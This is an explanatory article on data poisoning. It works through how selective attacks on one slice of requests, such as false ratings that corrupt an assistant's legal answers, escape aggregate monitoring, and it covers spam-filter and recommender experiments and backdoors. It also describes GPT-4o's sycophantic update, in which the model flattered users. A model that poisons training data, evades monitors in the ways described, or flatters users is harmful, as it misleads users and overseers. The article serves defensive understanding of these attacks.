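# Selective and indiscriminate poisoning: how an attack on some kinds of request escapes a learning system's monitoring

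## What is poisoning, and what makes an attack selective?

Poisoning means corrupting the data or feedback a system learns from in order to change how it behaves later. Any system that takes some of its training material from outsiders is vulnerable. Examples include a spam filter that learns from reported messages, a shop that recommends products based on customers' ratings, and a language model that learns from public web pages. An indiscriminate attack makes such a system worse at everything, while a selective attack makes it worse only for one group of users or one kind of request.

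According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against software that wrote detection rules for computer worms. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, lists cases from outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned language from the people who talked to it, picked up offensive statements from them, and its conversation in general became worse. In a narrower case, involving a single search phrase, extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels labelled "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

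### The feedback loop

An operator might run an assistant that answers questions on any subject and retrain it every week. Users can click thumbs up or thumbs down under each answer. On Sunday night the operator trains the model on the week's ratings, which makes answers like those users approved of more likely and answers like those they rejected less likely. Before releasing the new version, staff check the share of test questions it answers correctly, the mean user rating in a small trial, and the rate of complaints. Each is an aggregate metric, one number averaged over all requests. If none of them has worsened, the new version replaces the old one on Monday and starts to collect its own ratings.

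Some real loops run much faster than this. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor serves a version to users, turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from their interactions into reward signals, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions, and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours. For Composer 1.5, they report the improvement as three averages: how often the model's edits stayed in the user's code (up 2.28%), how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up (down 3.13%), and response time (down 10.3%).

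Averages do catch some faults. Composer drifted into asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward included no penalty for not writing code. The overall rate of edits fell, and Cursor noticed and changed the reward. But a fault that no average tracks can get through, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Offline tests had looked good, and users in the trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and relied on the test and trial results. It began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout.

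That fault was accidental, but an attacker can cause the same general kind on purpose. In the weekly assistant, this takes only user accounts. Suppose someone opens a few hundred of them and asks legal questions all week, giving a thumbs down to every sound answer and a thumbs up to every answer with the wrong filing deadline. They rate answers on other subjects honestly. If the false ratings outweigh the genuine ones on legal questions, Monday's version will give everybody worse legal advice, while its recipes and code will be as good as before.

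### Three axes

The standard vocabulary comes from a group at Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes, and *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) developed the scheme using spam filters as the example.

The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes what the system learns through its training data. An exploratory attack leaves the system unchanged and looks for inputs it already gets wrong, as when a spammer misspells the words a filter looks for. *Wild Patterns*, by Biggio and Roli, uses the more common names, poisoning for causative attacks and evasion for exploratory ones.

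The second axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets something past the system that it should stop, while an availability attack keeps the system from working properly for legitimate users. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues linked availability attacks mostly to false alarms, such as good mail sent to the spam folder. Their 2006 definition covered both false alarms and misses, if there were enough of them to make the system useless.

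The third axis is specificity. A targeted attack aims at one input or a small set, while an indiscriminate attack aims at a very broad class. Barreno and colleagues state that the three axes are independent, which gives eight classes of attack. The four causative classes are enough to show that harm and specificity vary independently. The spam cases below follow their examples, and the assistant cases apply the same idea to the weekly loop.

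| Attack | Spam filter | Weekly assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, integrity | One planned spam message gets through | It stops refusing one kind of forbidden request |
| Targeted, availability | The filter blocks one particular legitimate message | It refuses or botches ordinary legal questions |
| Indiscriminate, integrity | Some variant of a spam message gets through, no matter which | It stops refusing forbidden requests of any kind |
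| Indiscriminate, availability | The filter blocks a large part of all legitimate mail | It refuses or botches ordinary requests of every kind |

The attack in the first row may need only harmless mail. Suppose the spam will read "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The attacker first sends harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that looks only at single words cannot tell them apart. Once the filter has retrained on the harmless message as good mail, the spam is much more likely to get through. The attacker must make sure that the retraining happens before the spam campaign starts.

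Later writers have tended to merge the second and third axes. Cinà and colleagues define them separately, but when sorting actual attacks they place indiscriminate poisoning under availability and targeted poisoning under integrity. NIST, whose classification draws on theirs, does the same and classifies attacks on whole subgroups as targeted. This describes most published attacks reasonably well, but it leaves no obvious place for the second row of the table. The 2006 paper had a cell for that case, a system made unusable "for one person or service".

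The missing row matters for detection. NIST notes that standard performance metrics can usually detect availability poisoning because it degrades them so much. That reason concerns the attack's breadth, which is the third axis. An attack that ruins the assistant only for legal questions is an availability attack by the original definition, yet it need not lower an overall score much.

"Targeted" has other meanings too. Biggio and Roli warn that some authors use it for an attack that aims at a particular wrong answer, whichever inputs are affected. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts backdoors, which depend on a hidden trigger, as a special case of targeted poisoning, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses them as its example of a targeted attack. "Selective" is therefore a less ambiguous word for harm confined to one part of the traffic.

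### Target damage and collateral damage

Saying exactly how selective an attack is requires marking the requests it targets. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) uses a filter function F, which returns 1 if a request x belongs to the targeted part and 0 if it does not. The requests with F(x) = 1 are the slice. For the assistant, F might return 1 for every legal question. F can also pick out a group of people if something in their requests, such as a dialect, identifies them.

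Let f be the model trained on clean data, g the model trained on the same data with the poison added, and y the correct answer to x. Then:

target damage = Pr[g(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1] − Pr[f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1]

collateral damage = Pr[g(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0] − Pr[f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0]

Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the slice, and collateral damage is the rise outside it. If the assistant used to get 10% of legal questions wrong and now gets 35% wrong, target damage is 25 percentage points. If its error rate on everything else went from 8% to 8.5%, collateral damage is 0.5 percentage points. We subtract the earlier error rate because the model may have been poor on the slice before the attack. An attacker who wants a selective attack aims for high target damage and low collateral damage, using little poison.

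Jagielski and colleagues measure both quantities on test examples that the attacker has not seen and that were not used in training. This matters because an attack on a slice, such as legal questions, has to work on questions nobody has asked yet. They contrast their approach with an earlier attack that made an image classifier fail on a hand-picked set of green cars but was not tested on any others.

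The formulas assume that an answer is either right or wrong, which suits a spam filter better than an assistant that writes paragraphs. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, let the measure of an attack's success take any value between 0 and 1, such as a score for how toxic a reply is. Target and collateral damage can still be calculated by replacing the error rate with an average of such scores. Somebody has to supply the scores, however, and in a system that learns from ratings, the most readily available scores are the ones the attacker is corrupting.

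The filter function F puts attacks that look quite different on one scale. At one end, F returns 1 for a single input, such as one exact question about one company, and everything else counts as collateral. At the other end, F returns 1 for every request, so there is no collateral and the attack is indiscriminate. Barreno and colleagues had already called specificity "a continuous spectrum" in 2006. F makes that precise, because the share of requests with F(x) = 1 can range from almost none to all.

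Jagielski and colleagues argue that an attack on a subgroup, in the middle of the scale, is stealthier than an attack on everything and can do more harm than an attack on a single input. An attack on everything harms everyone but is hard to miss. An attack on a single input harms very few people and requires the attacker to know that input in advance. Cinà and colleagues point out that attacks built for specific test examples should not be expected to carry over to others. How well a subgroup attack works depends on whether a model can go wrong on the subgroup without also going wrong on similar inputs, which has to be tested by experiment.

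### How a backdoor differs

A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. NIST credits the first backdoor to *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues, who added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the false label, and then misclassified any image that carried the patch. In text, the trigger can be a meaningless string such as "cf", which early attacks on language models used.

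In the notation above, a backdoor can look like a selective attack whose F returns 1 when the trigger is present. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) similarly describes the triggered inputs as an "adversarially constructed subpopulation" and notes that ordinary validation may show little or no loss. But the attacker has to create that subpopulation, since hardly anyone ends a question to an assistant with "cf" by chance. A selective attack targets a slice of requests that already exists, and the people it harms are asking ordinary questions, unaware of any attack.

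According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Someone must add the trigger to the input. The person who poisoned the assistant's legal answers can close the accounts after the Sunday retraining, because other people's legal questions will elicit the poisoned answers.

A backdoor leaves no bad answers in the logs until someone uses it, whereas a selective attack produces them every day, and some of the users who receive them will complain or click thumbs down. The operator therefore has evidence of the selective attack, though it may be spread thinly over many conversations.

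Some cases are borderline, mostly those where the trigger is something people say anyway. Fendley and colleagues describe experiments that taught language models to link James Bond or Joe Biden with positive sentiment. Many ordinary requests mention James Bond, so this kind of attack is in effect a selective attack on a topic. Their review uses the term "identity trigger" for poisoning that works on unmodified inputs, but finds that most attacks on language models do insert a trigger. Much of the evidence on language models therefore concerns backdoors, and it may not hold for attacks on ordinary requests.

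AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) gives a simpler example of poisoning by topic. Someone fills free web pages with the claim that eating lettuce cures cancer, and a language model trains on those pages. The model then repeats the claim to a patient who asks an ordinary question about treatment.

### What the attackers want

An indiscriminate attacker wants to make the system useless, or at least to make people stop trusting it. Barreno and colleagues suggested that the attacker might aim to make an administrator switch off an intrusion detector. A more recent motive is hostility to AI itself. Red Hot Cyber, citing The Register, describes a project called Poison Fountain, which reportedly has five members, including employees of major American AI companies. The project supplies web pages, probably of subtly faulty code, for AI developers to collect and train on, in order to make their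 models worse.

Selective attackers usually have a narrower interest. Barreno and colleagues imagine an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to block traffic to a competitor's web store. The assistant's attacker could be a firm that sells legal advice and wants the free alternative to be bad at law. The firm would have no reason to damage the assistant's answers about recipes. The most selective attacker, who targets a single input, may be a spammer with one message to deliver. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants a trigger that only they can use. NIST cites work in which researchers poisoned face recognition systems so that sunglasses or earrings served as the trigger, which could help someone get past a camera on a particular day.

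These aims require different amounts of secrecy. An attacker who wants the detector switched off has no reason to hide its poor performance from the administrator. The legal-advice firm, however, loses its gains once the operator notices and restores last week's version, so it needs the assistant to stay in service with its average performance intact. According to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), such attacks are harder to detect because they cause no significant overall drop in performance.

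## How much of a selective attack shows up in an average?

An average weights the attacked slice by its share of the traffic, so even severe damage to a small slice barely moves it. The definitions of target and collateral damage are enough to calculate how far the average moves, and from that how many answers an operator would have to check to distinguish the change from chance. The weekly assistant is an invented example, so we calculated every figure for it below ourselves, using published formulas where they exist.

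### The dilution formula

Let p be the slice's share of all requests. A model's overall error rate is p times its error rate on the slice, plus 1 − p times its error rate on everything else. Writing this out for the poisoned model and for the clean one, and subtracting, gives:

change in overall error rate = p·T + (1 − p)·C

Here T is target damage and C is collateral damage. The slice contributes p·T to the change, and all other traffic contributes (1 − p)·C.

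Suppose the assistant answers 90% of requests correctly, both on legal questions and on everything else, and legal questions make up 1% of its traffic. An attack then lowers its success on legal questions to 50% and doesn't affect other requests. Here p = 0.01, T = 0.40 and C = 0, so the overall error rate rises by 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. Average success falls only from 90% to 89.6%, even though the error rate on legal questions rises from 10% to 50%.

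The attacker has to keep C very low because it has a weight of 0.99 in this example. Jagielski and colleagues expect C to stay low if the slice is distinct enough for the model to learn the poisoned behaviour separately.

Engineers who test changes to websites already use the formula for the case C = 0. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, write it as the effect on the affected users multiplied by their share of all users. They both worked at Microsoft, and they report that a feature that appears in few Bing searches typically changes the overall figures by less than 0.1%. Any team whose feature reaches less than 20% of traffic must therefore also report the feature's effect on that traffic alone.

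The formula can go wrong when a company averages each user's requests first and then averages over users, so that heavy users do not dominate. The slice's share of requests is then the wrong value for p. Suppose 99 people ask four questions each about other subjects, and 4 people ask one legal question each. Legal questions are 4 of 400 requests, or 1%, but the people who ask only legal questions are 4 of 103 users, or about 4%. The attack therefore lowers the per-user average by about 1.6 points instead of 0.4. If most legal questions came from a few heavy users, that average would fall by less than 0.4 points.

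### How many ratings it takes

Suppose the operator pays reviewers to rate a random sample of answers each week as right or wrong, so that the attacker has no influence on the ratings. The operator knows from long experience that the normal error rate is 10%, and wants an alarm that goes off in at most 5% of weeks without an attack (a one-sided 5% level) and in at least 80% of weeks with one (80% power).

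In a sample of N ratings, the observed error rate scatters around the true rate e with a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)/N). To limit false alarms to 5%, the operator must set the alarm line 1.645 standard deviations above the old rate, e₀. To catch 80% of attacks, the new rate, e₁, must lie 0.842 standard deviations above that line. Adding the two distances and solving for N gives the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*:

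N ≥ ( (1.645·√(e₀(1 − e₀)) + 0.842·√(e₁(1 − e₁))) / (e₁ − e₀) )²

The attack raises the average error rate from e₀ = 0.10 to e₁ = 0.104, and by the formula, detecting this rise takes about 35,000 ratings. Among legal answers alone, the error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.50, and the formula gives only 6 ratings. The formula's normal approximation is poor for such small samples, and the exact binomial calculation gives 8. The operator raises the alarm if at least three of eight legal answers are wrong, which happens in 3.8% of ordinary weeks and 86% of attacked ones.

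If the reviewers sample evenly from all traffic, they must rate about 800 answers, on average, to find the eight legal answers they need (600 if six were enough), and about 1,300 to be 95% sure of finding eight.

An indiscriminate attack is much easier to detect. If success on all requests falls from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 69 ratings. NIST calculates the same shift for a factory whose defect rate rises from 10% to 20%, and gets 102 because it uses 90% power. The indiscriminate attack causes 25 times as many extra wrong answers as the attack on legal questions, but the operator needs only about 1/500 as many ratings to detect it.

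This gap widens as the slice shrinks. For small shifts the numerator hardly changes, so N grows in proportion to 1/(e₁ − e₀)². With no collateral damage, e₁ − e₀ is p·T, so the number of ratings needed to detect the attack in the average is proportional to 1/p². Inside the slice, the operator needs eight ratings whatever p is, and finding them by sampling all requests evenly takes a number of samples proportional to 1/p.

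| Slice's share of traffic | Fall in average success | Ratings needed to see it in the average | Ratings needed if the operator looks only at the slice, sampling evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | about 390 | 80 |
| 1% | 0.4 points | about 35,000 | 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 points | about 3.5 million | 8,000 |

Medical statisticians face the same problem with cancer drugs that work only against certain mutations. According to Simon (2013), in *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology*, if a share γ of patients can benefit and the drug does nothing for the rest, a trial open to everyone needs about 1/γ² times as many patients as one restricted to those who can benefit. But *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* notes that organisers of a restricted trial must screen more people to find the eligible ones, just as the reviewers must go through 800 answers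 to find the eight that respond to legal questions.

Data from real traffic give similar savings. One of Deng and Hu's experiments moved a block of related searches on the results page, which affected only 1.27% of sessions. When they took into account which sessions the change could have affected, the variance of their estimate fell to 1.75% of what an ordinary analysis gave, so the same precision would need about 57 times less traffic. The simple scaling, 1/p, predicts 79 times less.

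All these figures assume that the attacker cannot influence the ratings. If the operator relies on thumbs up and thumbs down from users, the attacker can raise the average directly. In a week with 100,000 ratings, the attack on legal questions turns about 400 thumbs up into thumbs down. An extra 4,000 thumbs up from the attacker's accounts, on any subject, would bring the average back to 90%.

### Watching a hundred slices at once

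Deng and Hu knew which sessions their change could affect, but the operator does not know which slice an attacker has chosen and so has to watch many. Suppose there are 100 slices, each with 1% of the traffic. With the three-out-of-eight rule, each slice has a 3.8% chance of a false alarm in an ordinary week, so the operator would investigate about four false alarms a week.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the 100 slices then gets a false alarm rate of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. At that rate, each slice needs 13 ratings by the normal approximation and 19 by the exact calculation, with an alarm at eight or more wrong answers. Sampling the slices evenly therefore takes about 1,900 ratings in total, still 18 times fewer than the average needs.

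The correction is practical when the damage is severe. If the attacker does only 5 points of damage to the target instead of 40, it requires about 660 ratings per slice, or 66,000 in all. Dilution also happens inside a slice. If the attack affects only questions about filing deadlines, and these are 5% of legal questions, a 40-point rise in their error rate raises the rate for legal questions as a whole by only 2 points.

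In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues discuss this trade-off for software that predicts which patients will return to hospital. They consider checking accuracy in each subgroup more sensitive than checking the average, but they say the eventual power of such a check is unclear because it must correct for multiple tests.

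*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) measures a similar trade-off in an audit of language models. The method ranks 141 candidate tasks by suspicion and tests the top few. Testing three tasks per model instead of one found 45 more of the attacked tasks without flagging any clean models. Testing ten found another eight but flagged three of the eight clean models. These tests examine the model's outputs, not user ratings, so the exact figures do not apply to the assistant.

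### Ordinary drift

So far the only obstacle has been sampling error, which more ratings can reduce. But T and C compare a poisoned model with a clean one trained on otherwise identical data, and the operator has no such clean model. The operator can only compare this week with earlier weeks, and sees:

observed change = D + p·T + (1 − p)·C + sampling error

D is drift, the change that would have happened without any attack. The rest of the new training data may make the model better or worse, and users may ask different questions. Suppose the assistant gets 20% of coding questions and 5% of recipe questions wrong. If coding's share of traffic grows by 3 points at the expense of recipes, the overall error rate rises by 0.45 points even if the model doesn't change, which is more than the rise caused by the attack on legal questions.

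More ratings shrink the sampling error towards zero but don't reduce the drift, D. If D varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 1 point, the operator must set the alarm line 1.645 points above the normal rate to keep false alarms to 5%, even with unlimited ratings. The attack's 0.4 points would then set off the alarm in about 11% of attacked weeks. To reach 80% power in a single week, p·T would have to be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the drift, which for this attack means a standard deviation below 0.16 points. If the attack continued, the operator could reach the same power by averaging over 39 weeks, but only if the drift in each week were independent of the last.

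Published measurements suggest that 0.16 points is a hard standard to meet. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a test of one model on the same coding tasks with different limits on memory and processing power. Success rates differed by 6 points between the tightest and loosest limits, and by just under 2 points across a moderate range. The company had also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, but had not measured the effect. An operator who keeps the hardware and settings constant can avoid much of this variation.

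Some variation is due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at coding tasks and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. Repeated runs average out this noise, so it belongs with sampling error rather than drift. But an operator who runs a test only once before each release could not distinguish a fall of 0.4 points from the noise.

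In hospitals and factories, the same problem shows up as too many alarms. A common monitoring tool, the p-chart, raises an alarm when a proportion moves more than three standard deviations from its usual value, counting only sampling error. With a million ratings a week, the assistant's limits would be 10% plus or minus 0.09 points, and ordinary drift would exceed them almost every week. Mohammed and Laney (2006), in *Overdispersion in health care performance data*, warn that very large samples have this effect. Laney's solution, described in *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan*, is to estimate from past data how much the proportion really varies between periods and widen the limits accordingly. With a drift of 1 point, they would widen to about 3 points either way. The false alarms would mostly stop, but the attack would stay well within the limits.

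The operator can remove part of the drift by serving last week's version and the new one to random groups of users at the same time, so that both groups ask the same mix of questions. Estimating two error rates takes about 71,000 ratings of each version. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the poison from that of everything else the new version learned that week. If honest feedback improved all other answers by 0.4 points, the average would not move, even with perfect measurement. Feng and colleagues point out more generally that performance in subgroups can change without any change in the overall figure.

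Drift matters less within the slice of legal questions, where the attack raises the error rate by the full 40 points. That rate may well vary more from week to week than the average does, but a 40-point rise would be easy to see even if the standard deviation were 5 points.

### When selectivity does not hide an attack

An attack on a large share of traffic shows up in the average. With a drift of 1 point, 40 points of damage on the targeted requests become detectable once those requests make up about 6% of traffic. An attack on all coding questions would probably reach that share, but one on legal questions probably would not.

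Even a little collateral damage makes an attack much easier to detect in the average. In the original example, a C of 0.4 points doubles the fall in the average and cuts the number of ratings needed from about 35,000 to about 9,000. Simon also shows that if a drug is half as effective in the other patients, a trial open to everyone needs only 4/(γ + 1)² times as many patients as the restricted one. By the same formula, an attack that did half as much damage outside the slice as inside would need at most four times as many ratings in the average as in the slice, however small the slice.

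Two accidents at Anthropic show how this can happen in a running service, although the faults affected requests according to how the servers handled them, not by subject. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic, describes the first. On August 5, 2025, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Even if all of these requests had failed, the average success rate would have fallen by only about 0.8 percentage points. Users complained, but staff found the early reports hard to tell from normal variation, and the company's tests did not detect the problem. On August 29, an unrelated change sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and complaints spiked. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

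In the second case, in spring 2026, a bug made the company's coding assistant lose track of its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The change that caused it had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days after release. It says users who reported problems or posted specific, reproducible examples helped it find this bug and two other faults from the same weeks.

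Complaints can reveal an attack because people say what went wrong, but a selective attack is diluted in the total number of complaints, as in any other aggregate. Suppose the assistant handles a million requests a week and one wrong answer in a hundred leads to a complaint. The attack on legal questions raises the total from about 1,000 complaints to 1,040, an increase close to the size of ordinary chance variation. But if staff sort complaints by subject, they will see complaints about legal questions rise from 10 to 50. This works only if users recognise the bad answers. Someone who receives a wrong filing deadline may not find out until the deadline has passed.

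Some failures are so strange or so harmful that a single case is enough to alert the operator. Another of Anthropic's faults in August 2025 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed the change that caused it after eight days, compared with 30 for the misrouted requests, though by then it was already investigating complaints. In the assistant's case, a user might lose a lawsuit because of a false deadline and trace the loss to the answer. If such an event almost never happens otherwise, one report would stand out. Even if it followed only one request in 10,000, the operator would have an 80% chance of seeing at least one case within about 16,000 requests, provided the user reported it.

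## What happened when both kinds of attack were tried on spam filters and recommenders?

So far we have assumed that an attacker can damage one slice and leave the rest alone. Researchers first tested this between 2004 and 2010, on spam filters and on recommenders that suggest films or books. Those systems were simple, so we shouldn't expect the same success rates against modern ones. But their simplicity makes it possible to follow an attack from a poisoned message to the wrong decision it causes, and to see why a test for poison missed it.

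### How SpamBayes scores words

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Let a be the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and b the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Then:

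word score = a / (a + b)

The filter pulls this score towards a default value, strongly for words it has seen in only a few messages and hardly at all for common ones. To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, those with the most extreme scores, and treats them as independent evidence. Fisher's method, a standard statistical procedure, combines them into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a score of 0.15 or less means legitimate, a score above 0.9 means spam, and anything in between is labelled "unsure". An "unsure" label is nearly as bad as "spam" for a legitimate message, because some mail programs move unsure messages out of the inbox.

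Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. The word "tender" appears in 10 of the legitimate messages and none of the spam, so its score is 0 before the adjustment towards the default. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages that contain "tender". After retraining, a is 100/5,100, almost ten times b, and the score is 0.91. The same attack on a more common word, found in 200 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages, would raise its score only from 0.09 to 0.37. The scores of words that the attacker leaves out fall very slightly, because those words now appear in a smaller share of the spam.

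Nelson and colleagues assume that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for example every week, on all the mail it receives. The attacker can write any text in the body of a message but cannot choose the headers, and the organisation labels all the attacker's messages as spam. Those labels are correct, so checking them would not expose the attack.

### One method, two lists of words

Adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score without changing the score of any other word in it. An attacker who doesn't know what mail the victim will receive should therefore include every possible word. An attacker who knows the exact message to block needs only the words in that message. Nelson and colleagues present their two attacks as the extremes of a single method, in which the choice of words alone determines whether the attack is indiscriminate or selective.

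The indiscriminate version is the dictionary attack. One form used a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words, including slang and common misspellings, from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. A third simulated an ideal attack containing every possible word. The training data were 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the emails of the energy company Enron. With 101 attack messages added, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail as spam or unsure. The ideal attack soon made it label all legitimate mail as spam.

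The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages are very long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. An operator who monitored the volume of text would notice the attack at once.

The selective version is called the focused attack. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who doesn't want the victim to receive competing bids, and so sends the victim spam containing the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees. To test the attack, they used an inbox of 5,000 messages and 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages as targets, one at a time. They assumed that the attacker could guess each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages and only 30% of the words guessed, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With nearly all the words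 guessed, the attack kept the target out of the inbox about 90% of the time. Partial guesses work because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while the scores of the other words hardly fall.

The experiment measured only the effect on the targets, so it gives no direct figure for collateral damage. The defence that the group tried next gives indirect evidence of it.

### Reject On Negative Impact

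The defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter may learn from it. In the first version the steps were:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from mail that already has labels.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the 50 validation messages and compare their errors.
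4. Repeat with new draws, five times in all, and average the difference.
5. Reject the candidate if it makes the filter substantially worse.

This defense worked perfectly against the dictionary attack in a small trial. The researchers tested seven variants of the attack, 15 times each, along with 120 ordinary spam messages. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter accepted by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cutoff between the two figures therefore separates the groups completely.

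RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused message changes the scores of the words it contains, which come from a target email that hasn't arrived yet. RONI counts errors on 50 validation messages, all of them old mail. If few of these share many words with the target, their scores hardly change, none crosses a threshold, and the error count stays the same, even though the filter may now be certain to block the target.

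Adding the target message to the validation set would not have been enough for RONI to detect the attack. Blocking the target would add only one error, while training on an ordinary spam message sometimes made the filter misclassify more than four legitimate messages. An operator would need to add many messages resembling the target, which would require knowing what the attacker was targeting. RONI also tests candidate training messages one at a time, while a focused attack can spread its effect over hundreds of messages.

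In 2010 the Berkeley group published a more careful test, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages, 100 validation messages per trial, and a cutoff based on how much ordinary mail changes the filter's accuracy. RONI again rejected every dictionary message. It also rejected about 3% of harmless mail, and the filter's success on legitimate messages fell from 97% to 95%. Training took about a hundred times as long. The results for the focused attack, with attack mail at 1% of the whole training set, were:

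| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets that still counted as legitimate, without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI did help a little against the best-informed attackers. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew them all, probably because a longer list of words overlaps more with other people's mail. In the second case, about four in five targets still failed to reach the inbox. The rejection rates are also indirect evidence that most focused messages did little collateral damage, since they affected other mail too little for RONI to reject them.

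Nelson and colleagues tried a second defence, which recalculates the two thresholds from the data after each round of training. If an attack raises the scores of all messages by a similar amount, their order stays the same and new thresholds can still separate them. In a preliminary test against the dictionary attack, the filter stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all real spam as unsure. The defence depends on all scores shifting together, which does not happen in a focused attack.

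### How neighbours' ratings become a recommendation

A recommender has no labels to check, only opinions. The usual method at the time, collaborative filtering, predicts how much someone will like an item from the ratings of people with similar taste. The user-based version finds the users whose past ratings correlate best with yours, often the top 20, and calculates:

predicted rating = your average + Σ w·(neighbour's rating − neighbour's average) / Σ w

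Here w is the neighbour's similarity to you, and the sums run over the neighbours who have rated the item. The site then recommends the items with the highest predictions.

Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues give a small example in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2006). Alice has rated several books, and the real user most like her, with a correlation of 0.94, gave a sixth book 2 out of 5. A system that uses only the single nearest neighbour therefore predicts that Alice will dislike the book. Eve, the book's author, then creates three fake accounts. One of them happens to correlate perfectly with Alice and gives the book a 5. It becomes Alice's nearest neighbour, so the predicted rating rises from 2 to 5 and the system recommends the book to her.

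The item-based version compares items instead of people. To predict Alice's rating of a book, it finds other books with a similar pattern of ratings across users and takes a weighted average of the ratings she gave them. This makes Eve's task harder, because her accounts contribute only part of each book's pattern and she cannot change Alice's ratings of other books.

### Did accuracy measures reveal the attacks?

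Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested attacks by fake users on about a million ratings from MovieLens, the film recommender that their research group ran. They added between 25 and 100 fake users to 7,463 real ones. In the more effective attack, each fake user gave 22 target films the highest or the lowest rating and rated every other film close to its average, to resemble as many real users as possible. The attack was selective by film but not by user, since the attacker wanted to change everybody's recommendations for those films.

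The measure of overall accuracy was the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted rating and the user's actual rating. No attack raised it by more than 0.023 on the five-point scale. Yet 100 fake users could raise the predictions for the target films by 1.3 points in the user-based system. The average number of target films in a user's top 40 recommendations rose from 0.57 to about 11.5. With only 25 fake users, it still reached about 8, and the error rose by just 0.006.

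The dilution formula explains most of this. The 22 films had received 1% of all the ratings, so a shift of 1.3 points in their predictions could add only about 0.013 to the average error. Mean absolute error also compares predictions only with ratings that people actually gave, so it could not count any error for the one film of the 22 that had no ratings. Less popular films were also the easiest to push into user-based recommendations, so the films most exposed to the attack had the least data for detecting it. Similarly, the focused attack targeted mail that had not yet arrived.

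Lam and Riedl concluded that the evidence neither supported nor refuted their expectation that standard measures cannot detect such attacks. Researchers often treat a difference of about 0.02 in mean absolute error between two algorithms as significant, so a careful operator might notice the larger attacks. Lam and Riedl advised operators to watch the usual measures "but worry anyway".

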